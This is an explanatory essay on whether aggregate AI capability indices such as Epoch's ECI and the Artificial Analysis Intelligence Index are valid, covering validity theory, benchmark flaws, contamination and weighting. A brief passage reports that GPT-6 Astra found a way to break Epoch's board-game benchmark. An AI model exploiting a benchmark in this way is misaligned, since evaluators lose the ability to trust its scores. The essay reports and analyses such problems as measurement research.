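# Are aggregate AI capability indices valid? How to build, test and use a single capability score

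## What a capability index is and what it means for one to be valid

An aggregate capability index is a single score that summarizes how well an AI model does on many different tests. AI developers, journalists and government agencies use such scores to rank models, track the pace of progress and compare one country's models with another's. IQ scores and grade averages summarize people's performance in a similar way, and they raise the same question of whether the number measures what its users think it measures. Psychologists call this the question of validity, and they had studied it for decades before anyone tested a language model.

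An index combines results from benchmarks, each of which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A single benchmark is easy to understand but soon stops being useful. Once every leading model scores 97% or 99%, the differences that remain are mostly noise, a state known as saturation. This usually takes one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The benchmarks used also change from one model to the next. A developer in 2023 would report results on reading and common-sense questions that nobody runs now, while a 2026 model comes with results on long programming jobs that no 2023 model could have attempted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind,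 offers a way to "stitch" such results onto one scale. There is also demand for a single number from people such as officials who want to know whether Chinese models are catching up and can't easily tell from a table with sixty columns.

Strictly, an index scores a model configuration, meaning one model at one effort setting. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has five such settings, from low to max, and a model that reasons for longer before it answers will often score higher. A single score can also include work by more than one model. When Anthropic's safeguards flagged a task, Claude Fable 5 could pass it to an older model, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from the same outlet, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one well-known index.

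### Three indices and an arena

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests together on one scale. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The scores come from Epoch's own test runs, outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Where a model has several effort settings, Epoch takes the highest score on each benchmark. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, but the index belongs to Epoch alone, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Anthropic uses its own version, which gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 162.1, as cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's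 notes on Epoch AI point out that Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because most of the benchmarks in its version are internal.

The firm Artificial Analysis produces the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AA Index) and runs the tests itself. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, nearly all in English and mainly in text. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the index may not suit every use, but claims that no existing metric gives a more useful overall comparison of language models. Press reports on new models often quote the index. For example, the DeepLearning.AI article on Claude Opus 5 began its account of the model's performance with its score of 61 on an earlier version.

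The third index comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST. CAISI fits an IRT model to 35 models' results on individual tasks from 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and some of them are not public. *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) uses the index to place that Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier.

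Arena Elo looks similar on a chart but comes from human votes instead of benchmarks. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A rating formula borrowed from chess turns the votes into scores. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 400 points above should win ten for every one it loses. There is no answer key, so the rating measures what voters prefer. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites evidence that selective reporting by commercial developers skewed the comparisons. CAISI also calls its scores "IRT-estimated Elo", but those scores do not come from votes.

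### Correlation, reliability and validity

Much of the evidence for or against an index takes the form of correlations. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Suppose five models score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a hard benchmark, and 50, 85, 95, 98 and 99 on an easy one. The ordinary correlation is about 0.85, since the easy benchmark flattens out at the top. The order of the models, though, is identical on both. Rank correlation (Spearman's version is the usual one) replaces each score with its rank before comparing, and here it equals exactly 1. With no ties, the formula for *n* models is

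ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If the top two models changed places on the easy benchmark, and the bottom two did as well, Σd² would be 4 and ρ would fall to 0.8.

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Epoch AI ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. The runs agreed fairly well with each other, but the developer had claimed 65%. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test settings. Such gaps are common. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes tests in which one model scored from 74% to 80% depending on configuration.

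A score can pass every check of this sort and still not measure capability. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit of ten benchmarks for AI agents, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. These agents would get the same score every time, so the score is consistent, but it doesn't measure whether they can book a flight.

### Construct validity, from 1955 to Messick

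In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly validated a test by checking it against an outcome they cared about, or by arguing that its questions were a fair sample of some known body of material. In an example from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), an employer has no interest in whether applicants can arrange blocks, but a block test may still predict something about their work. Neither method helps with a trait such as anxiety, which has no single accepted outcome to check a test against and no complete list of questions to sample from. Cronbach and Meehl called such a trait a construct, an attribute that nobody observes directly and that test performance is supposed to reflect. General AI capability fits this description well, because there is no agreed list of the tasks that make it up and no single outcome would settle which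 of two models has more of it.

Their remedy was to collect many pieces of evidence and check whether one interpretation fits them all. Suppose a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. A correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale would support the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims would count against the ambition interpretation.

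Cronbach and Meehl also explained how a measure can come to be trusted over the standard that first justified it. People first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Later they trusted it over that sense, because its readings were more regular and because the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands. Index makers would similarly like an index to go from being a summary of benchmarks to being a better measure than any of them. They have some of the regularities but nothing like the kinetic theory.

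Forty years later, Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it, not to the test itself. He had already written in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990) that validity is "a matter of degree". The same ECI value could therefore be good evidence that one model is broadly stronger than another but poor evidence that it is safe to release. Some measurement theorists object that Messick conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. The objection has merit, but anyone who audits an index has to answer both questions.

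Messick named two ways an interpretation can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct. An index made up mainly of English and mainly of text tasks has this problem if readers take it as a measure of general intelligence. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the construct affects the scores. A model scores too high if it was trained on the test questions, and too low if it has trouble with the answer format. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, as the Claude Fable 5 case shows. An evaluator who marks a refused task as a failure understates what the model can do, but describes quite accurately what a customer gets.

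### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks cover the construct. Caban reports an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions onto the model capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. An index built from those questions could provide no evidence about loss of control, however careful its statistics.

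Convergent evidence is a high correlation between different measures of the same construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly agreed. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often did not, with many correlations near or below zero. These safety benchmarks may still be well made, since "bias" may cover several different things, but an average of them would be hard to interpret. Agreement is also stronger evidence when the tests have different formats, because in one of the paper's analyses a shared answer and scoring format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared concept did.

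Tests of different constructs should correlate less than tests of the same construct, and a result showing this is called discriminant evidence. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, does poorly by this standard. One of its questions mentions a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or through poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also found that reasoning benchmarks correlate with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as the benchmarks within each group correlate with one another, which favors a single score over separate scores for reasoning and knowledge.

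Criterion evidence relates a score to an outcome outside the index. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete about half the time. Relating the ECI's arbitrary points to minutes and hours seemed a useful check, but METR's time horizons are now among the ECI's 59 inputs, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence that the index is valid.

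### What benchmarks pass on to an index

Few benchmark makers collect evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, and 29 expert reviewers read the 445 that introduced a relevant benchmark. Only 53.4% of the 445 gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

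The review is evidence that the field's habits were poor, but it misses many of the newest tests in the three indices because it stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement was also only moderate (0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect).

Kearns argues that combining many separate measurements of one capability, as an index does, should give a better estimate than any single one, by the law of large numbers. That is right as long as the errors are independent. If 16 benchmarks each have a typical error of 10 points and the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 2.5 points. If the errors correlate at 0.3, the average has a typical error of 5.9 points, and adding more benchmarks of the same kind cannot bring it below about 5.5. There is good reason to expect shared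 errors, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates the gap between open and proprietary models, and adding more popular benchmarks would not correct it.

Other faults are easier to repair once found. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its main tiers, and Epoch now rescales the old scores to account for this.

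Building an index requires decisions that a single benchmark does not. Its makers choose which benchmarks to include, how much weight to give each, and what to do about benchmarks a model was never run on. They also assume that capability can be measured on a single scale, which fits poorly for a model that excels in one field and is mediocre in all others. Epoch acknowledges that such a specialist may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

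## Stating what the index measures and choosing its inputs

Whether a model that excels only at mathematics should get a low score depends on what the index is supposed to measure. Measurement theorists distinguish two possibilities. In a reflective measurement model, a hidden ability causes the benchmark scores, and the index estimates that ability from them. The mathematics specialist has less general ability, so its low score is correct. In a formative measurement model, the chosen benchmarks define the index, much as a basket of goods defines a cost-of-living index. The specialist's low score then results from the builder's choice of benchmarks, and another builder could reasonably choose differently.

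### What follows from each reading

In its simplest form, a reflective model gives the score on benchmark *i* as

xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ,

where θ is the model's ability, λᵢ is how strongly the benchmark responds to ability, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the score. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, two benchmarks should correlate by the product of their λs. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the correlation should be 0.72. A benchmark that correlates with none of the others probably doesn't measure the ability, and the builder has a reason to drop it. Benchmarks that respond equally well to ability are also interchangeable, in the way that one good thermometer can replace another.

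A formative index is a weighted sum, C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and its inputs need not correlate. Rents and food prices may move in opposite directions, but dropping rents for that reason would make a cost-of-living index worse. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which combines five distinct signs of a newborn's condition that also need not correlate. They cite a 1991 article by Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox, who argued that the usual checks for agreement among the parts of a test make sense only when the parts are effects of one underlying trait.

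Safety tests are an AI example. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for turning down harmful requests, while over-refusal benchmarks penalize it for turning down harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse correlation between the two. An index of how well models handle risky requests needs both, but a builder who selected benchmarks by correlation would drop one.

Dropping a part can also reverse a ranking. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding, 60 in science and 20 in vision, and model B scores 60, 50 and 70. B leads on the simple average, by 60 to about 53. Without vision, A leads by 70 to 55. On a formative reading, both rankings are right because the two averages measure different things. On a reflective reading, the reversal is a sign that one ability may not explain all three scores.

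### What the publishers say, and what they need

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it measures "a broad, underlying capability useful across many tasks". This is a reflective claim, and the index depends on it because the set of benchmarks changes. An older version of Epoch's overview listed 41 benchmarks, and there are now 59. Comparing models across such a change makes sense only if the old and new benchmarks measure the same thing. Epoch's criteria for choosing benchmarks are more mixed. It looks for ones that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". Diversity helps a reflective index, since very different tests have little in common except the ability. Economic value is a reason to include a benchmark in a formative index, but it doesn't make the benchmark a better indicator of a hidden trait.

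Artificial Analysis calls its index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence". The index is largely formative, although the word "intelligence" suggests a hidden trait. The firm chose four categories and weighted them equally. Part of the score rewards a model for not making up answers, separately from how many it gets right. In one set of office tasks, a model that breaks a rule gets no credit even if it finishes the work. Avoiding made-up answers and following rules matter to customers whether or not they track ability. The parts of the index therefore don't need to correlate, but the firm does need to justify its choice of parts, because changing them would change what the index measures.

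*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 model configurations that had scores on the same twelve benchmarks in a July 2026 snapshot of the firm's leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. At that level, two indices built from six benchmarks each, with none in common, should correlate at about 0.96. A builder could therefore swap many inputs without changing the broad ranking much, although the order of the top few models could still change because their scores are close together.

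CAISI's term for its scores, "IRT-estimated Elo", describes how they are estimated more than what they measure. The method is reflective because it assumes that a single ability governs the chance of success on every task. The choice of domains does not follow from that assumption, and cybersecurity is a separate domain partly because a government has reasons to care about it. The scores are most safely read as measuring ability in the five fields CAISI tested. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators should state their theory of capability openly, and that scores built on different theories measure different constructs and are not directly comparable. By that standard, rescaling an ECI score would not make it equivalent to an AA Index score.

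High correlations don't prove that a hidden ability exists. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Kearns suspects that the dominant factor earlier studies found in benchmark scores was a proxy for model size rather than a capability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the possibility that companies may work on each domain separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure that every release improves on all of them. Scores would then rise together with no deeper cause, and a benchmark would stop being a good substitute for the others as soon as developers lost interest in its domain.

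Epoch has a benchmark of puzzles from a game whose name it keeps secret. Models have improved at it, even though developers are unlikely to have trained on that game. If progress came only from developers working on each task separately, models should improve little on tasks that nobody trains for. The result therefore favors some kind of general ability, but one game is weak evidence.

### Which domains are in and which are missing

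Most benchmarks test short tasks done on a computer. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarking's shortcomings and describes an excessive focus on text models and one-time tests. Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning, speech and performance in 16 languages, including Swahili and Burmese, but excludes these results from its main index, the AA Index. A developer could double its model's usefulness to Swahili speakers without changing the model's score on that index.

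The AA Index covers vision partly and awkwardly. One of its evaluations asks questions about long PDF documents. Models that accept images receive pictures of the pages as well as the extracted text, while other models receive only the text. Index builders often leave out visual tests because many models can't take them. Zhu set aside the only multimodal benchmark in his main battery because requiring it would have cut his sample from 96 configurations to at most 66.

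Long projects are harder to cover. The AA Index includes AA-Briefcase, with tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. But the model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work, and later tasks may start from reference documents that every model receives. This keeps the comparison fair, but a model never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes, which is much of what makes a long project difficult. The ECI includes the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare an AI's work on real projects from freelancing platforms with a human professional's.

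Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch also gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research reports. The best closed models did well on well-defined tasks like coding but fell short on those that called for broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment. An index made up mostly of well-defined tasks would not show that weakness. One remedy, proposed in Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, is to enter AI work in contests and reviews where people already judge one another. For instance, the official judges of the 2025 International Math Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones.

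Physical work is nearly absent. Epoch suggests testing whether a model can talk a less-skilled technician through repairing a factory machine, but in August 2026 it thought models could not yet do this. Smaller tests exist, such as one on spotting mistakes in furniture assembly, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that models have improved a lot on it.

An omitted domain has a weight of zero, so a model can get worse at it and keep its score. This distorts comparisons most when developers neglect different domains. Epoch raises the possibility that makers of open-weight models put their more limited resources into a few central domains, such as coding, and neglect many others that have economic value. If so, an index heavy in coding would make these models look closer to the frontier than they are. An auditor could check by adding several obscure tests and seeing whether the gap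 between these models and the frontier widens.

A builder can't identify missing abilities from correlations among the existing benchmarks. The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, point out that an ability which nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, explains none of the differences between them. Factor analysis, the standard way of finding hidden traits in test scores, will therefore not detect it. Benchmark names are also a poor guide. The team profiled 14 benchmarks on 18 abilities and compared what each was meant to measure with what its questions demanded. For nine of them, including sets of SAT and LSAT questions, the overlap was 0%, and the highest overlap was 40%. These figures depend on the team's own list of abilities, and the team is promoting its method as a replacement for indices like the ECI. Still, anyone checking coverage should read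 a sample of the questions as well as the labels.

### Saturated and flawed benchmarks

Zhu cites a study that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and older ones more often. An index builder needs a rule for identifying saturated benchmarks. Desai and colleagues excluded a benchmark if the normalized gap between the best model and the median model was below 0.05. Epoch gives a model a score in a single domain, such as mathematics, only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

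Saturation affects different indices in different ways. In a simple average, it hides real differences between models. If three of nine benchmarks no longer separate two models, a 9-point gap on the other six shrinks to 6 points on the index, and progress seems to slow. The ECI keeps old tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because they still separate older models and help place old and new models on the same scale. The drawback is that the scores on many of these tests come from developers' own reports.

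Errors in a benchmark's tasks can keep scores below 100%. SWE-bench Verified, one of the ECI's inputs, asks models to fix real software problems and runs tests on their solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model might not be able to score above about 84% without cheating. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and progress may have seemed to slow because scores were approaching this limit. Replacing the benchmark with a similar one may not help, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

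Other inputs to the ECI have different faults. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study that ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older knowledge test. About 1.2% of those questions had wrong answer keys, which is too few to matter when one model scores 60% and another 80%, but enough to make a comparison between two models near the top less reliable. Epoch AI (2025) found that the tasks in OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, are simple and often depend on how the model interprets an ambiguous instruction. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break EBR-bench, Epoch's own board game benchmark.

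A benchmark flaw changes the ranking mainly when it affects some models more than others. A false ceiling pushes the best models' scores together, random errors in the answer key add noise, and an exploit raises the scores of only the models that find it. Stanford University (2025) warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models and penalize better ones.

Epoch's rescaling corrects for lucky guesses as well as known errors. The formula is

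corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) / (highest possible score − guessing score).

On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing scores 25% on average, so a raw score of 55% becomes 40% after correction. In the first version of FrontierMath, an estimated 43% of the problems are faulty, so the highest possible score is 57% and a raw score of 40% becomes 70%. If only 30% of the problems were faulty, the same raw score would become 57%, so the result is sensitive to the estimated error rate. The correction also assumes that no model gets credit on a faulty problem, which is false if a model has memorized the wrong answer in the answer key.

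In October 2026 Epoch launched Benchmark Reviews, an auditing project that Stewart describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Mantell and Stewart announced eight reviews later that month. One benchmark was graded Verified, three were graded Flawed, and four had too little information for a verdict. Eight reviews are too few to show how common bad benchmarks are. A benchmark graded Flawed may still belong in an index. If the fault lowers every model's score in the same way, rescaling may be enough. If it favors some models, or if nobody can estimate its size, the builder should drop the benchmark and publish the index with and without it.

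### Public and held-out tasks

Once benchmark questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intended it. Reusing old questions increases this risk, and Bean and colleagues found that 38% of benchmarks reuse existing benchmarks or exams. Held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public, offer some protection. One of the nine evaluations in the AA Index uses a private set of 657 tasks, and CAISI also has private tests. Epoch prefers widely used benchmarks, which offer less protection because developers have the most reason to optimize for them.

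If training on the questions adds 10 points to a model's score on each of six out of nine benchmarks, its simple average rises by 6.7 points with no gain in ability. A sign of this is that the model does much better on public tests than its held-out results would predict, compared with other models of similar strength.

Testing models on a newer version of the same task is another way to check how much they rely on prior knowledge. Epoch's researchers tested models on Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy video game that models know a lot about, and then on its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. Prior knowledge of the old game therefore can't be the only reason for the model's success. But because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, we can't tell from these two figures how much prior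 knowledge helped.

Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from checking it for errors. In MMLU, for example, outsiders found the wrong answers because they could read the questions. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Briefcase, so readers can judge what kind of tasks it contains. For an index that governments use, it would be sensible to include both public and private tests in each domain and to let an independent auditor read the private ones.

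### One harness or many sources

A harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it any tools it needs and records its answers. Artificial Analysis runs every model under identical conditions. The ECI takes its scores for 13 benchmarks from Epoch's own runs, for 32 from outside leaderboards and for 14 from developers' reports, so the scores come from many harnesses.

Even simple settings differ between evaluations, including temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The Decoder reports that three common testing tools use default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 for GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis generally uses 0 for models that don't reason before answering and 0.6 for those that do, while Epoch AI uses each model developer's default.

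Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. On ten benchmarks the rankings agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where models' free-form answers had to match a label exactly, the average correlation was only 0.25. HELM's prompts included worked examples and those of Desai and colleagues did not, which probably changed how the models formatted their answers. Only three models appeared in both studies, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a harness can sometimes change how models rank.

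Developers' self-reported scores are sometimes close to independent results. Epoch AI's *Self reported GPQA* compares developers' scores on GPQA Diamond with Epoch's own runs. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch measured 84.8%. Mistral reported 48.6% for Mistral Large, and Epoch measured 51.3%. Both differences are within the margin of error. But the comparison covers only one model per company on one benchmark, and it can't show which results a company chose not to publish. Epoch acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick, and says that its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the effect because they report scores whatever the outcome.

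A single harness removes these differences but introduces an error that all its tests share. If the harness works badly with one company's models, their scores fall on every benchmark, which looks the same as lower ability. The grader can also be a shared source of error, since Desai and colleagues found that the effect of scoring format was especially strong when a language model acted as judge. Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies for AA-Briefcase to reduce bias toward any one model family. When scores come from many sources, an error usually affects one benchmark at a time, and it may appear as a jump in a model's score when a new source is added. An auditor could run a few benchmarks under two harnesses to see which problem is larger.

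### Taking the best score across settings

Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across its effort settings and the outside companies that host it, as long as the versions share a name and a release date. Epoch AI says it does this because the index should capture the upper end of what a model can do. It listed settings separately in an earlier table, where GPT-5 mini at medium effort had an ECI of about 142. Artificial Analysis still lists settings separately, which is why Zhu's snapshot contained 548 configurations.

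The highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose a model has five settings, each with a true score of 60%, and random error in each run has a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five runs, one per setting, will average about 63.5%. An equally able model with only one setting will average 60%. In practice the settings differ in ability and the advantage is smaller, but it still favors models that more people have tested in more ways. A model's score would creep upward as testers add runs, even though the model has not changed.

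A model's best scores may also come from different settings on different benchmarks, so the combined score may not describe any configuration that someone can run. This matters less to a safety regulator, who often wants to know what a determined user could get the model to do. A company choosing a model to buy would do better with a separate entry for each setting, listed with its cost. In a statistical fit, however, a model with five entries counts five times, so its particular strengths have more influence on which benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

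## Setting the weights by hand

After choosing the benchmarks, a builder must decide how much each one counts. Epoch AI and CAISI leave this largely to a statistical model, while Artificial Analysis sets the weights by hand. In version 5.0.1 of the AA Index, each of the four categories counts for 25%, split among its evaluations as follows.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
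|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Simulated business projects | 15% | Yes |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a terminal | 15% | No |
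| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics research problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% | No |

The firm gives two general reasons for its choices. When it launched version 5 in October, it said the index covers tasks that reflect real-world use today (Artificial Analysis, 2026). When it announced version 4.2 in early September, it also said it wanted to prevent gaming by putting more weight on held-out tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Private tests had 40% of the weight in that version and have 60% now.

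These reasons explain some of the weights. In coding, for example, the private benchmark outweighs the public one. In science the public one counts for more, perhaps because it tests research in a terminal, which looks more like real work than a set of physics problems does. Neither reason explains why a benchmark should count for 15% and not 12%, or why science should count as much as all office work. The firm has also changed the weights. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 34% to agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, 24% each to coding and science, and 18% to general abilities.

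The benchmarks in the index vary widely in length. CritPt's 40 problems make up 10% of the index, so each is worth a quarter of a point, while each of the 657 tasks in AutomationBench-AA is worth less than a hundredth of a point.

### Weights for particular occupations

Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for six fields: finance and accounting, strategy and operations, law, healthcare, engineering, and economics. It weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks, using a taxonomy in the style of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. In the legal index, legal knowledge counts for 30%, agentic office work for 25%, reasoning and not making up answers for 15% each, long documents for 10%, and using business apps for 5%. AutomationBench-AA counts for 35% of the strategy and operations index, seven times its weight in the main index.

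This rule is better grounded than four equal categories, because anyone with data on how lawyers spend their time could check it. But how often a capability appears is a poor guide to how much it matters. Lawyers rarely cite a case that doesn't exist, but one such citation can ruin a filing. The weights also clearly involve judgment. Every weight is a multiple of 5%, and Artificial Analysis gave legal knowledge 35% in an earlier version, although legal work is unlikely to have changed much since. The legal weights are also applied to several tests that aren't specific to law, including HLE-Diamond, an academic exam the index uses to measure reasoning.

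### Nominal and effective weight

The percentages in the table are nominal weights. A benchmark's effective weight is its actual influence on the ranking, which depends on how widely the models' scores are spread. If an index gives 50% each to two uncorrelated benchmarks with standard deviations of 20 and 5 points, the weighted standard deviations are 10 and 2.5. Squaring these gives variances of 100 and 6.25, so the first benchmark contributes about 94% of the index's variance and almost entirely determines the ranking.

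Correlated benchmarks also gain influence through each other. The effective weight of benchmark *i* is then

εᵢ = cov(wᵢxᵢ, C) / var(C),

where xᵢ is the score on the benchmark, wᵢ its nominal weight and C the index. The effective weights always add up to 1. For two benchmarks with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the top line for the first is w₁²σ₁² + w₁w₂ρσ₁σ₂. If the two benchmarks in the example correlate at 0.79, the average that Zhu found on the firm's leaderboard, their effective weights are 82% and 18%. These figures hold only for the group of models in the data. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones may have almost no influence on the order of the top ten.

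The units of a score can also act as a hidden weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the benchmark score and, at the benchmark's published weight of 15%, 0.75 points to the index. If the firm had divided by 1,000, the same lead would add twice as much to both, with no change in the published weight.

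*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) compared nominal weights with actual influence in six well-known indices. It measured a component's importance as the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. In a 2008 university ranking from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but only about 9% of the total importance. The paper also found that often no set of positive weights would have given the components the importance the publishers intended, because of how the components correlated.

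Giving every component the same spread does not solve this. In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a dean rates professors by giving equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work, after adjusting the three scores to have the same spread. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and publications correlate with neither. By the same measure, teaching is almost three times as important as publications. The AA Index may have a similar problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts toward coding and Terminal-Bench-Science toward science, and together they make up 25% of the index, but in both the model works in a terminal under the same harness. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with a shared format tend to rank models alike, so skill at working in a terminal may affect the index more than any single weight in the table suggests.

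Nominal weights have one exact meaning, which is the rate at which a gain on one benchmark makes up for a loss on another. In the AA Index, one point on AA-Briefcase offsets three points on GDP.pdf. Within AA-Omniscience, correct answers count for 10% of the index and a low hallucination rate counts for 5%, so a model whose hallucination rate rises by 10 points can make up the loss by answering another 5% of the questions correctly. The same rise would require another 6% in the finance index and another 2% in the strategy and operations index.

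### When two models swap places

Suppose models A and B have the following scores. The last two columns show their totals under equal weights and under the weights the firm used in June (34%, 24%, 24% and 18%).

| | Agentic work | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights | June weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| Model B | 45 | 50 | 45 | 55 | 48.8 | 48.0 |

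B leads under equal weights, but A leads under the June weights. Both weightings are defensible, and the firm used both within five months, though for slightly different categories.

Real models can be just as close. On version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 53. Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a scientific programming test, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. SciCode and Terminal-Bench each had a weight of 10%. Moving some weight from one of these tests to the other would favor one of the two models, and nothing about coding in general determines which test should count for more.

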